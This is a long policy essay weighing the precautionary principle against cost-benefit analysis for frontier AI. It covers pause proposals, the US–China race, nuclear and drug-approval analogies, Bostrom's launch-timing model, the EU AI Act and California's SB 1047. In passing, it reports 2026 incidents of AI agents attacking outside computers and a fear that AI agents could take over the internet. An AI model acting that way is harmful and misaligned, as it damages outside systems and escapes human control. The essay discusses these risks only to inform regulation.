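The philosopher Per Sandin suggests judging a precaution only against the danger it addresses. Doctors who give surgical patients antibiotics are taking a precaution against infection, even though heavy use breeds resistant bacteria. Steel replies that nobody setting a policy on antibiotics should ignore resistance. He is surely right, and a regulator considering an AI pause has as much reason to consider its side effects.

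### Consistency and proportionality

Steel proposes making precautions proportionate to the threat, and he defines proportionality by two requirements. *Consistency* means that the rule used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. *Efficiency* means choosing the least costly precaution that passes this test.

The rule "if an energy source might cause serious harm, ban it" fails the consistency test because it would ban both nuclear power and the coal plants likely to replace it. To adjust the rule, Steel would have the regulator first choose a safety target and then find the least demanding standard of evidence that gives consistent advice, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The regulator can also choose a milder remedy than a ban, such as stricter safety requirements for nuclear plants.

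This avoids the contradiction without making the principle trivial, because Steel still forbids using uncertainty as a reason for endless delay. But it reintroduces some comparison of costs. The regulator must examine a precaution's side effects to test for consistency and compare the costs of different precautions to test for efficiency. Efficiency resembles the cheapest-means reading of "cost-effective" in the Rio Declaration, so the regulator doesn't have to show that the extra safety is worth the cost.

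Two regulators with different safety targets could also reach opposite decisions. Sometimes no version of the principle yields consistent recommendations. Steel accepts that the principle cannot justify the precaution in those cases, so the regulator needs some other way to decide. Sunstein predicted that amended versions would increasingly resemble a weighing of health benefits against health costs, or even of all benefits against all costs, and Steel's version moves part of the way there.

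### A burden of proof gives an answer

The paralysis argument is weakest against a law that assigns the burden of proof and sets a default. For example, if a law bars the sale of new drugs without adequate evidence that they are safe and effective, a drug that lacks this evidence stays off the market. The agency does not have to prove that its refusal is safe, because it is not the one applying to sell the drug.

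Patients may die while they wait for the drug. This is a serious harm, but it doesn't make the law contradictory. So a reversed burden of proof need not forbid every option. This leaves Sunstein with the more modest objection that the law may lead to the wrong decision because it doesn't count deaths caused by refusal.

An agency can apply such a law without comparing costs. But lawmakers make that comparison themselves if they use it to set the standard of proof, as in the release case, where the model must be at least 97.5% likely to be harmless. They could also divide the burden of proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Alessandra Arcuri in which opponents of an activity must provide some evidence that it might cause serious harm, and its proponents must provide information about it to get approval.

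### Slowing down without stopping

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. He worried that AI was speeding up its own development. The Hugging Face attack also worried him, and he feared that a similar group of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

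But Amodei does not want to stop. In September he warned that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers. The November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), set out his ideas for legislation and called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

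Like the paralysis argument, this position identifies dangers on both sides. The strong principle, as Sunstein reads it, would forbid Amodei's middle course too, because slower progress still carries some of the risk of building AI and some of the risk of falling behind. To defend that course, Amodei has to show that its combined risk is lower than that of the alternatives, and people who want a halt have to show the same for a halt.

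Amodei also has a commercial interest in the answer. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern is probably sincere but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic and rely too much on the industry to regulate itself. This is a reason to check claims about the dangers of a pause carefully, but it doesn't show that they are false.

### If others keep going

In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause, saying "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress, which quotes him, thought it would be foolish not to test whether China was open to talks.

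This objection succeeds only if Chinese developers would continue during an American pause and are close enough to overtake American developers. A Chinese lead would also have to be more dangerous than continued American development, and the United States would have to lack a better way of holding Chinese developers back.

An agreement could stop both sides, but it would be difficult to verify. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes the company's warning that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever secretly continued could take the lead. The White House has taken steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China, but a hotline would not establish a verified pause.

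The size of the American lead is disputed. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the best Chinese models several months or more behind and finds that limited access to computing power is holding Chinese companies back. Anthropic also thinks democracies have a substantial lead in computing power. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports an estimate that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will have only 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. But Chinese models remain close to the frontier, partly because Chinese companies use smuggled chips and data centres abroad.

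Suppose a Chinese developer is eight months behind the leading American developer and keeps advancing at the same speed as the leader did. A six-month American pause would leave the American developer two months ahead, while a one-year pause would leave it four months behind. The gap might close more slowly if the Chinese developer had been learning from American models, because it would have no new ones to learn from during a pause.

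Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei has claimed more about the danger of a Chinese lead than he has shown. A lead might be small, brief or limited to a few abilities, and military power also depends on things like manufacturing and energy. Bauschard asks why we should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those.

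The United States can also slow China down without racing it. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate on Anthropic's behalf, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China catches up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. If they are right, that advantage is probably large enough to allow a short pause as well as a slowdown.

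As a hypothetical example, suppose the leader's AI has a 5% risk of causing a catastrophe if development continues, and a 2% risk if the leader pauses for safety research and stays ahead. If a rival takes the lead during the pause, the risk is 8%. The pause is then safer as long as the chance of being overtaken is below 50%. If a more careless rival would raise the risk to 20%, the pause is safer only if the chance of being overtaken is below about 17%.

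Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), accepts that a rival could overtake the United States but still wants a pause. He thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead would last. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

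Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how long safety research needs. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and that the right choices could make it very small. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei mostly asserts this. If Lifland is right about the time required, neither a slowdown by the United States alone nor a pause shorter than its lead would be enough.

The same problem arises between companies. If one company stops, its competitors can carry on, whereas a law could stop them all. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) argues that a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its competitors do. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says the driver must stop, not just slow to 50.

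The comparison is persuasive if there is only one car. But if a competitor could cause the same catastrophe at about the same time, one company's decision to stop would reduce the risk only if it delayed the competitor or persuaded others to stop. Häggström supports a strategy called Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness, which relies partly on persuading others, but nobody knows how well the strategy would work.

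### Late defences and unused computing power

Amodei expects AI to be one of the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. A pause could delay these defences. The delay would matter if attackers would get stronger tools in the meantime, existing models would be inadequate against them, and defenders would adopt newer models quickly enough.

If a pause stopped every developer, neither attackers nor defenders would get new frontier models, though attackers could still find new uses for existing ones. The danger is greater if only some developers stop. In Commey's baseline, for example, sophisticated attackers found substitutes for a withheld model sooner than defenders did. Giving vetted defenders early access would reduce this danger, but a halt that prevented anyone from training the model would rule that out.

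Amodei also thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models then were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying them to learning about human psychology from bacteria. Today's models, he writes, are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". But if existing models have that much to teach researchers, researchers could also study them during a complete halt. To prefer a slowdown on these grounds, Amodei would need to show that researchers would learn enough from the next models to justify the risk of building them.

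Another worry is that computing power would accumulate during a pause and then allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities, often called an *overhang*. This would happen only if companies kept adding chips and the pause ended abruptly. If computing power doubled every year, developers would have four times as much after a two-year pause as when it began. The jump would be more dangerous than steady progress if it left less time to find problems.

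A government could prevent this by limiting the growth of computing power or by ending the pause gradually. The extra power could also be useful. In Gan's model, a company uses it for safety research instead of restarting faster.

Lifland's estimates suggest that delaying only one part of development may achieve little. He estimates that delaying a pretraining run, the first and largest stage of training, by six weeks while research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. By contrast, if developers waited 60 to 90 days before using each improved model for AI research, full automation of that research would arrive about two months later. A 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted as an experiment, would delay full automation by about two weeks if the policy continued throughout the period of rapid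 progress.

A narrow pause of this kind seems more likely to achieve little than to cause harm. The overhang objection is stronger against a long halt if companies keep building data centres during the halt and face no limits afterwards.

### Which pauses are consistent

Steel's consistency requirement helps to sort these proposals. The rule "if an action could plausibly lead to a catastrophe, do not take it" would forbid continued frontier development. But if a Chinese lead could also plausibly cause a catastrophe, the rule would forbid a long halt by the United States alone, and the halt would fail the requirement.

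A verified pause by both countries is more likely to pass the precautionary test because neither could take the lead while both complied. So is an American pause clearly shorter than the American lead. A regulator could also require direct evidence of danger instead of mere plausibility. AI agents have already attacked outside computers, whereas nobody has observed the consequences of a decisive Chinese lead. But those attacks did little damage, so they are much better evidence that AI agents can misbehave than that the agents will cause a catastrophe.

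In the release case, the regulator is considering a six-month delay for one finished model. The developer could keep training its successor during the delay, so it need not lose much of its technical lead, and vetted defenders could use the model while everyone else waited. The race with China is therefore a much weaker objection to this delay than to a halt in training. The main drawback would be that other users go without the model's benefits for six months.

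## What delay and lost innovation cost

A cost-benefit analysis already includes those missing benefits, which come to $25 billion in the release case. Some opponents of precaution think any such figure is too low because it covers only foreseeable benefits. If inventors have to ask permission first, some inventions will never happen, and no analyst can value an invention that nobody has thought of.

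### The innovation principle and permissionless innovation

*Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Castro and McLaughlin, 2019) argues that governments should encourage inventions by default, because most benefit society and pose modest, reversible risks. Under this *innovation principle*, regulators should step in case by case, when the harm would be more than minor and they can reasonably expect that markets, liability and existing law will not deal with it.

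This is milder than Kaivanto's reading, which treats a false alarm as infinitely bad. Castro and McLaughlin accept the precautionary principle for nuclear power, because a mistake there could be catastrophic, but they didn't believe AI could cause a catastrophe. They called Elon Musk's warnings "nonsense" and quoted a robotics executive who thought a scientist was as likely to build a murderous AI as to build the space station from Lego by accident. That was easier to believe in 2019 than in August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's top danger level for cyberattacks. Someone who accepts the innovation principle could now reasonably put frontier AI in the same class as nuclear power.

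The policy analyst Adam Thierer defends a similar idea, *permissionless innovation*, under which people may try new technologies and business models unless someone shows a good reason to stop them. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022), he argues that the law should treat innovation as innocent until proven guilty, and that critics should have to prove the risk using cost-benefit analysis. Permissionless innovation is therefore also a burden-of-proof rule, with the burden on the regulator. In the release case, the developer could release the model despite the inconclusive tests.

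Thierer's main argument is that companies make products better and cheaper by selling imperfect versions and learning from the faults customers discover. If the law keeps the first version off the market until it is proven safe, later versions, including safer ones, may never arrive. Thierer cites the writer J. Storrs Hall, who blames regulation for interrupting this process in nuclear power, nanotechnology and aviation. Rules written in advance can also miss harms that only use would reveal, and they go out of date. The consultancy Deloitte found in a 2017 survey that 68% of US federal regulations had never been updated.

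Like Gans's case for learning through use, this argument fits a chatbot that gives bad tax advice much better than a $2 trillion cyberattack. Thierer accepts that some errors are too damaging to learn from, and would reserve the strictest controls for harms that are, for example, catastrophic, irreversible or highly probable. He thinks autonomous weapons already qualify. His list mixes severity with probability, and a harm apparently needs to meet only one condition. If so, even a 1% chance of a catastrophe would justify precaution. But Thierer also says that merely hypothesising a risk is not enough, so it is unclear how he would decide the release case.

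### McGinnis on existential risk

In *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022), the law professor John McGinnis argues that regulators cannot tell which lines of research might lead to an existential threat, partly because the threat is neither imminent nor probable. They would therefore hold back useful research without knowing whether they had made anyone safer. He adds that national rules might give hostile states an advantage and that nobody could verify an international ban. He would rather have governments subsidise AI that poses no such threat, which would also teach them about the dangers.

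Law & Liberty's *AI's Future* applies similar reasoning to the licensing agency that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to Congress. An official who licenses a product that goes wrong will be blamed, but hardly anyone will notice if the official denies a license to a company that would have done great good. Detailed licensing rules would soon be obsolete, while vague ones would leave investors uncertain. Established companies would cope with the agency better than start-ups, and could lobby it to keep competitors out.

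Figueroa and colleagues also expect regulators to be too cautious, but for a different reason. Many agencies have a duty to protect consumers but no duty to protect companies' profits, so they give too little weight to the profits lost to a ban. Both arguments are plausible, and a legislature that sets up a licensing agency should probably expect it to refuse licenses too often. The legislature could compensate by choosing a lower standard of proof or setting a deadline for decisions.

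The claim that the threat is improbable is weaker support for McGinnis's conclusion. CSIS's *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation* points out that NASA has spent $150 million a year finding and tracking large asteroids, though a collision is very unlikely. The Law & Liberty essay itself lists asteroids among the dangers that better AI might reduce. Lawfare also notes that governments often regulate in other fields where nobody can fully quantify the risk.

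The argument about imminence has weakened with time. According to the essay, governments should wait to regulate against an existential threat until it is closer and they know more about it. AI agents have since attacked outside computers, and developers now test for particular dangerous abilities. A regulator who can test a finished model doesn't have to guess which research will become dangerous. McGinnis's objection is still strong against rules for early research, when there is no model to test.

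### The cost of closing nuclear plants

Claims about lost innovation are hard to check because nobody can observe an invention that never happened. The effects are easier to measure when a government takes away a technology that people already use.

After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany closed eight of its seventeen nuclear reactors within months and two more by the end of 2017. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) trained an algorithm on hourly data from 2010 to 2017 to predict how much electricity each German power plant would generate with and without the closures. They estimated the effect of the phase-out as the difference between the two predictions. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power.

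The 2020 working paper put the cost of Germany's nuclear phase-out at $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from deaths caused by air pollution. World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out*, which covers an early version of the research, reports about 1,100 extra deaths a year. In the version published in an economics journal, Jarvis and colleagues lowered the total to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths.

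The closures also removed some risk of a nuclear accident. If an accident would cost €300 billion, the closures would have to remove a 1% annual chance of one to be worth €3 billion a year, and a 2.7% chance to be worth €8 billion. That is equivalent to one accident every 37 to 100 years at just ten reactors. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the phase-out worthwhile. In a 2015 survey, more than 81% of German residents supported the phase-out.

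Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) found that Japan's reactor shutdowns also led to deaths, but by making electricity more expensive. People used less of it, and more of them died during very cold weather. This supports Sunstein's point that expensive precautions can harm people's health, at least when they raise the price of something as essential as heating.

Castro and McLaughlin thought precaution made sense for nuclear power, yet nuclear power provides some of the best evidence of how much harm precaution can do. To justify a restriction, a regulator therefore has to consider how likely a catastrophe is, not just whether it is possible, and what people will use instead of the restricted technology.

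If a regulator holds back one frontier AI model, most users will keep using the models they already have, which are usually a less harmful substitute than the coal that replaced nuclear power in Germany. The German case would be a closer comparison if users switched to something more dangerous, such as an open-weight model without safeguards. Engineers could also estimate the chance of a reactor accident from decades of experience, which frontier AI lacks. The German and Japanese results are therefore good evidence that a precaution can kill people, but weak evidence about whether a particular restriction on AI would.

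### Medicines and sweeteners

Drug approval is a more familiar example of harm from delay. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) describes it as an application of the precautionary approach. Suppose a new heart drug would prevent 10,000 deaths a year, and the agency asks for another year of trials. If the drug turns out to be good, the delay will have led to about 10,000 preventable deaths. Nobody can identify the patients the drug would have saved, whereas people harmed by a bad drug can be identified and can sue. To judge whether the agency is too slow, an analyst also has to count the lives saved when extra trials expose dangerous drugs, across all the drugs the agency reviews.

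It is easier to judge whether a precaution was right when other countries decide differently. Figueroa and colleagues mention cyclamate, a sweetener that the United States banned even though there was limited evidence of harm in other countries, and thalidomide, a drug that the United States kept off the market. In countries that sold thalidomide, thousands of babies were born with severe birth defects. These comparisons suggest that American regulators were wrong about cyclamate and right about thalidomide.

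This kind of comparison would work less well for a frontier model. A country that refused thalidomide protected its own babies, but a country that refused an AI model could still suffer a cyberattack by someone using it abroad. Comparing that country with one that allowed the model would then understate the damage done by allowing it. The comparison would still be useful for harms that mostly affect the model's own users, such as bad medical advice.

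### False alarms and ignored warnings

If most alarms about new technologies were false, regulators would have reason to discount the next one. The best-known attempt to check is a chapter by Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). According to Irish Environment, they examined 88 cases in which critics said that governments had regulated a danger that never existed. They confirmed very few as false alarms. BusinessGreen's *Evidence backs greater role for environmental 'precautionary principle'* summarised the finding by describing early alarms as "rarely false".

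The agency has also documented missed hazards. Its first volume, in 2001, contained fourteen case studies. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, some involved warnings that were "loud and late" and still ignored. The second volume covers leaded petrol. PreventionWeb reports that some companies in that volume hid or disregarded evidence of danger to protect short-term profits, and that five cases show the benefits of responding quickly.

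A regulator cannot learn from these cases how often warnings are right, because the agency chose many of them from well-known hazards. It could have found fourteen warnings that came true whether people had issued twenty warnings in total or a thousand. The list of 88 alleged false alarms avoids this problem but has others. Critics can complain only about regulations they have noticed, so the list would miss a product that a company quietly abandoned because approval was too expensive. And an alarm that the investigators couldn't confirm as false was not necessarily about a real danger, because the evidence may still be incomplete.

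Opponents of precaution also choose examples that favor their case. Castro and McLaughlin list early calls to ban cars, fears about tracking chips in passports, and a New Jersey town that in 1982 banned pedestrians from wearing a Sony Walkman while crossing the street. These examples now look silly, but a case like thalidomide, where more caution would have prevented harm, would have weakened their argument.

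A harm may also fail to appear because a warning prevented it, and in hindsight that warning is easy to mistake for a false alarm. Castro and McLaughlin criticise governments that made Google ask permission for Street View, its collection of street-level photographs. But they also mention that Google blurred number plates and lowered its cameras in response to privacy concerns. Some of the feared harm may have been real before Google made those changes.

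So the regulator in the release case can't get a prior probability of harm from either set of examples. The examples also differ from frontier AI. Lead did its damage slowly, so officials who ignored the first warnings had decades to change their minds, but a regulator who wrongly dismissed a warning about a catastrophic cyberattack might be unable to correct the mistake. Scientists could also test children's blood for lead, while the evidence about human extinction is much less direct. The low rate of false alarms among environmental hazards may therefore be a better guide to AI-enabled cyberattacks than to extinction.

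### What the new model adds

As benefits of AI, Castro and McLaughlin mention Stanford software that analysed lung biopsies faster and more accurately than a leading pathologist, and the Law & Liberty essay says AI was crucial in discovering Covid vaccines. These benefits come mostly from specialised systems, which a rule about frontier models need not affect. Similarly, the ten costs that ITIF lists, including slower economic growth, higher prices and weaker national security, would mainly come from restricting AI in general.

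A regulator deciding on one release needs to know how much better off people would be with the new model than with the models they already have. The $25 billion in the release case is about a sixth of 1% of American GDP over six months. That seems like a lot for a single model to add, though not absurd for one that millions of people use at work.

The comparison with older models can change the decision. Suppose an analyst got the $25 billion by adding up the value of everything people would do with the new model, but they could get $20 billion of that from the previous one. The delay would then cost $5 billion. Waiting for safeguards would be better than immediate release if the chance of harm were above 0.31%, rather than 1.56%. The regulator should therefore wait even at the developer's own estimate of 1%.

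A company's expected earnings from a new model are a poor measure of what society would lose by delaying it. A scientist might use the model to make a discovery that benefits people who have never paid for it. An estimate based on what customers pay would leave out that benefit, so it could be too low.

### Paperwork, staff and computing power

Rules also cost money to follow. From the New World, a newsletter that opposes AI regulation, cites an estimate that a single federal reporting rule could take a business up to 1,140 hours. At $200 an hour, which is a guess, that would be $228,000. This would hurt a start-up with five employees, and dozens of such rules would hurt it much more. It would be trivial for the developer in the release case, where a six-month delay costs society about $137 million a day, or about $228,000 every two and a half minutes.

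Safety work, such as OpenAI's monitoring of its agents, costs more than paperwork and takes time that researchers could spend improving the model. Figueroa and colleagues argue that whoever can investigate harm most cheaply should do most of the investigating. That may be the regulator if diverting people and money from product development would badly hurt a company's chance of success.

Competition makes companies less willing to bear these costs. In one model of a winner-takes-all race, each company spends less on investigating harm than a monopolist would, because the effort weakens its position against rivals. The industry as a whole may still spend more than a monopolist, since several companies are investigating. A rule that applied to every frontier developer would remove some of the disadvantage, so companies might accept costs they would refuse to bear alone.

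### Benefits postponed and benefits lost

The release case assumes that the model's useful year ends on a fixed date, so a six-month delay destroys half of the $50 billion. If the model were instead useful for one year from whenever the developer released it, the delay would only postpone the benefits, at a cost of about $0.7 billion with a 3% discount rate. Waiting for safeguards would then be the better choice whenever the chance of harm was above about 0.05%.

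The original assumption is more realistic for frontier models, because better ones soon replace them. If a model arrives in the autumn instead of the spring, users never recover the months they went without it. The loss is limited if the next model comes out on schedule. But if the delay also pushes back every later model by six months, users stay six months behind for good, and the loss keeps growing.

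The loss is greater if a rule permanently slows innovation. Yun (2024), in *The Folly of AI Regulation*, warns that even a rule that fixes a particular harm can leave society worse off by slowing innovation. For example, if a rule lowered economic growth from 2% to 1.9% a year, output would be 1.9% lower after twenty years than otherwise, and 4.8% lower after fifty. Delaying a single model once is very unlikely to lower long-run growth, but requiring an agency to approve every AI product might. This is a good reason to limit an approval rule to the few models that could cause a catastrophe.

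Medical benefits are harder to classify as delayed or lost. If a cure arrives six months late, progress in medicine as a whole has only been delayed, but the patients who died in those six months have lost everything the cure could have given them.

### Bostrom on waiting for superintelligence

Bostrom builds his case around the people who would die waiting for superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, or 31 million in six months. If superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, many of them would die because of a delay. But they would also die if it killed everyone, so the best time to launch depends on how quickly safety research reduces that danger.

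In the basic version of Bostrom's timing model, people have a 2.5% chance of dying each year before the launch and about a 0.07% chance each year after a successful one. Safety research cuts the risk of a fatal launch by a fixed percentage each year. If only the life expectancy of people alive today counts, his formula gives the following best delays.

| Risk if launched today | Research cuts risk by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year | By 90% a year |
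|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

If launching today carries a 20% risk of death, and that risk falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year lowers it to 18%. About 2.5% of people die during that year. They would have had a 20% chance of dying in a launch today, so the wait deprives about 2% of the population, on average, of a successful launch's benefits. This loss nearly cancels the two-point reduction in risk, which is why the best delay is only eight months.

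At that point the risk is still about 19%, and the best choice under the model is to launch. If research halved the risk every year, the best choice would be to wait until the risk had fallen to 3.4%. So a different guess about the pace of research can change the recommendation from launching to waiting.

Many people would object to accepting a 19% chance of extinction at any pace of research. Part of their objection may be that Bostrom leaves out future generations, but his model also treats people alive today in a way that is hard to accept. He notes that the risk could equally represent the expected share of the population that dies. His simpler calculation, which accepts risks below 97%, would then favour a launch certain to kill 96% of people and give the rest 1,400 years each. A government that cared about anything besides total years lived would refuse.

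Bostrom makes the model more realistic in several ways. The best launch date usually moves later if people care less about the distant future or are reluctant to gamble with their lives. It moves earlier if life after launch would be much better than life now. People's interests also differ, since a healthy twenty-year-old can wait while researchers make the technology safer, but someone who is old or seriously ill has less time. An effective anti-ageing treatment that didn't require superintelligence would make a long delay much less harmful for everyone.

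Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, summarises Bostrom's message as "we should go for it", and Häggström counts the paper as a case for AI accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent. Both descriptions have some basis, but Bostrom also argues for a delay once the system is built, because he thinks safety research will go fastest when researchers have the finished system to study. Under a wide range of assumptions in his more detailed model, the best policy is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully.

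He also adds safety tests to the model. The best policy is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, which does better than any launch date fixed in advance. This policy is similar to a rule that holds a finished AI model until the developer has better evidence. It supports delaying release more than delaying training.

Bostrom's figures for deaths do not apply to the release case, because the model being released is not a superintelligence. Its developer can keep working on a successor during the six months, so superintelligence would be delayed by much less than six months, if at all. Bostrom also doubts that systems just short of superintelligence would lower death rates quickly, since new treatments need clinical trials and then time to reach patients around the world.

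### When a temporary delay lasts

Bostrom says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy, partly because real governments may handle a pause badly. If they pause too early, with no apparent benefit, people may refuse to pause later, when it would help more. Companies may put their effort into paperwork that does not improve safety. A pause that exempts national security could shift development towards military projects, with less public oversight.

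These risks also depend on the type of pause. A leading developer that uses up its lead on safety work runs fewer of them, because its pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, and an international ban longer still. Bostrom thinks that allowing release once a system meets safety standards might be better in theory than a moratorium, but that lawmakers could struggle to write standards that are sensible and precise enough.

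He also worries that a temporary ban could become permanent. Each time the end date approaches, officials may have the same reasons to extend the ban. Benefits that the government meant only to postpone would then be lost.

A legislature could guard against this in the release case by giving the delay an expiry date. The developer would carry the burden of proof for six months, and after that the regulator would have to justify withholding the model. But if the tests were still inconclusive, the model would be released with the original danger unresolved. A safer arrangement would let the regulator extend the delay if it could name a test likely to settle the question and say how long the test would take.

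## What AI laws and proposals make developers show

A regulator can order a delay like this only if a law allows it, and few laws do. The American states' laws on frontier AI and the EU's AI Act don't make developers get permission before releasing a model, but they do make them produce evidence. The laws differ in what the evidence must show, how convincing it must be, who judges it, and what happens to the model if the evidence is inconclusive.

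(China comes closer to an approval regime. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first pass a security assessment and register the model. But officials mainly look at the content of the model's answers, not at the risk of a catastrophe.)

### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with *systemic risk*, meaning that they are capable enough to do damage across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A developer may argue that its model is an exception, but it has to convince the European Commission. The burden of proof is therefore on the developer, although failing to meet it leads to extra duties, not a ban.

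A developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, secure it against theft, and report serious incidents. According to the European Commission's guidance, these duties cover any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The Act doesn't specify how small the remaining risk must be.

Developers can fill that gap by signing the EU's Code of Practice, which has a *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025). In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who led the drafting describe the Code as voluntary and the chapter as one way to meet the duties for systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considered the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

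A developer that signs the chapter chooses how much risk it will accept and writes that limit down in advance, with a safety margin. It may go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable, and it normally has to send the Commission's AI Office a report justifying that finding before release. In the release case, a developer with a limit of a 2% chance of disaster could probably release the model today, while one with a limit of 0.1% would first have to raise it and explain the change to the AI Office.

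One of the chapter's recitals invokes the precautionary principle. Signatories recognise that the principle matters for systemic risks that nobody can yet assess fully because the data are missing or poor. The modest conclusion is that developers should consider where research and adoption are heading when they list a model's risks. This is much closer to the Rio Declaration than to the Wingspread Statement.

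In another, stricter recital, signatories accept that they will often need to use at least the state of the art in testing and safeguards, unless systemic risk can be "conclusively ruled out" with a less advanced method. Doubt about the risk is therefore a reason to use the more advanced method, but it doesn't automatically prevent release.

Once a model is on the market, the European Commission needs a reason to act against it. Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the Commission may request safeguards if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. It may also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The article does not repeat the condition about a serious concern for these harsher measures, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still expect good evidence for a recall, since EU law requires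 measures to be proportionate. If the evidence is inconclusive, the model most likely stays on sale.

### Reasonable care and the vetoed California bill

California came close to imposing a stronger duty in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations in training. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. They could not have released a model that carried an unreasonable risk of such harm.

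An earlier draft required "reasonable assurance" that the model was safe, which sounded more like a demand for proof. The legislature softened this to "reasonable care" shortly before the final vote. Developers would also have needed a written safety protocol, a way to shut the model down, and a yearly audit, but not an official's approval to release it. The state's attorney general could have sued a careless developer but would have had to prove the case.

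Reasonable care is the usual standard in negligence law. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested a well-known cost-benefit test for it. Under this test, someone is negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden (*B*) is less than the probability of the harm it would prevent (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*), or *B* < *PL*.

In the release case, the precaution is the six-month wait for safeguards. Skipping it is negligent if *p*, the chance of disaster from releasing the model now, is above 1.56%, the same threshold above which waiting was better than release in the cost-benefit analysis. The developer could therefore release the model today under its own estimate of 1%, but not under a critic's estimate of 3%. Courts also consider factors such as industry custom, and judges rarely do this calculation with actual numbers, but it shows what kind of standard reasonable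 care is. SB 1047 combined that standard with a requirement that the developer explain itself in writing in advance, so the bill rested on both expected value and the burden of proof.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting. He has since become more interested in stopping model releases. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) reports on an expert panel's recommendations, which Newsom presented in November.

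### Models, uses or companies

Newsom's objection concerns which developers should have to show anything. The usual choice is between rules for models, triggered by, for example, the computing power used in training, and rules for uses, such as diagnosing patients or screening job applicants. Britain's government has favoured rules for uses. When a member of parliament asked in April 2026 about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities, the minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government would rather regulate nearly all AI where people use it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

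Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan find problems with both kinds of rule in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). Training compute is a crude measure of danger, and it gets cruder as developers find ways to improve a model after its main training run. Rules for uses put the work on hospitals, banks and other customers who know little about how the model was built. They also miss dangers that arise before there is a customer, such as the theft of a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate the few companies that spend the most on developing frontier AI, and look at how those companies behave as a whole. (Ball has since joined OpenAI, one of those companies.)

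The cyberattacks of summer 2026 support them on this point, because a rule for large developers could have applied to the companies' own experiments, while a rule about medical or financial uses would not have. The weakness of a rule for large developers, which Newsom saw in SB 1047, is that it would not cover a small company with a cheap but dangerous biology model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue mostly from expected value. They compare how much of the danger each trigger would catch with how many harmless businesses it would burden. Someone could accept their trigger and still want light or heavy duties for the companies it covers.

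### Laws that mainly require disclosure

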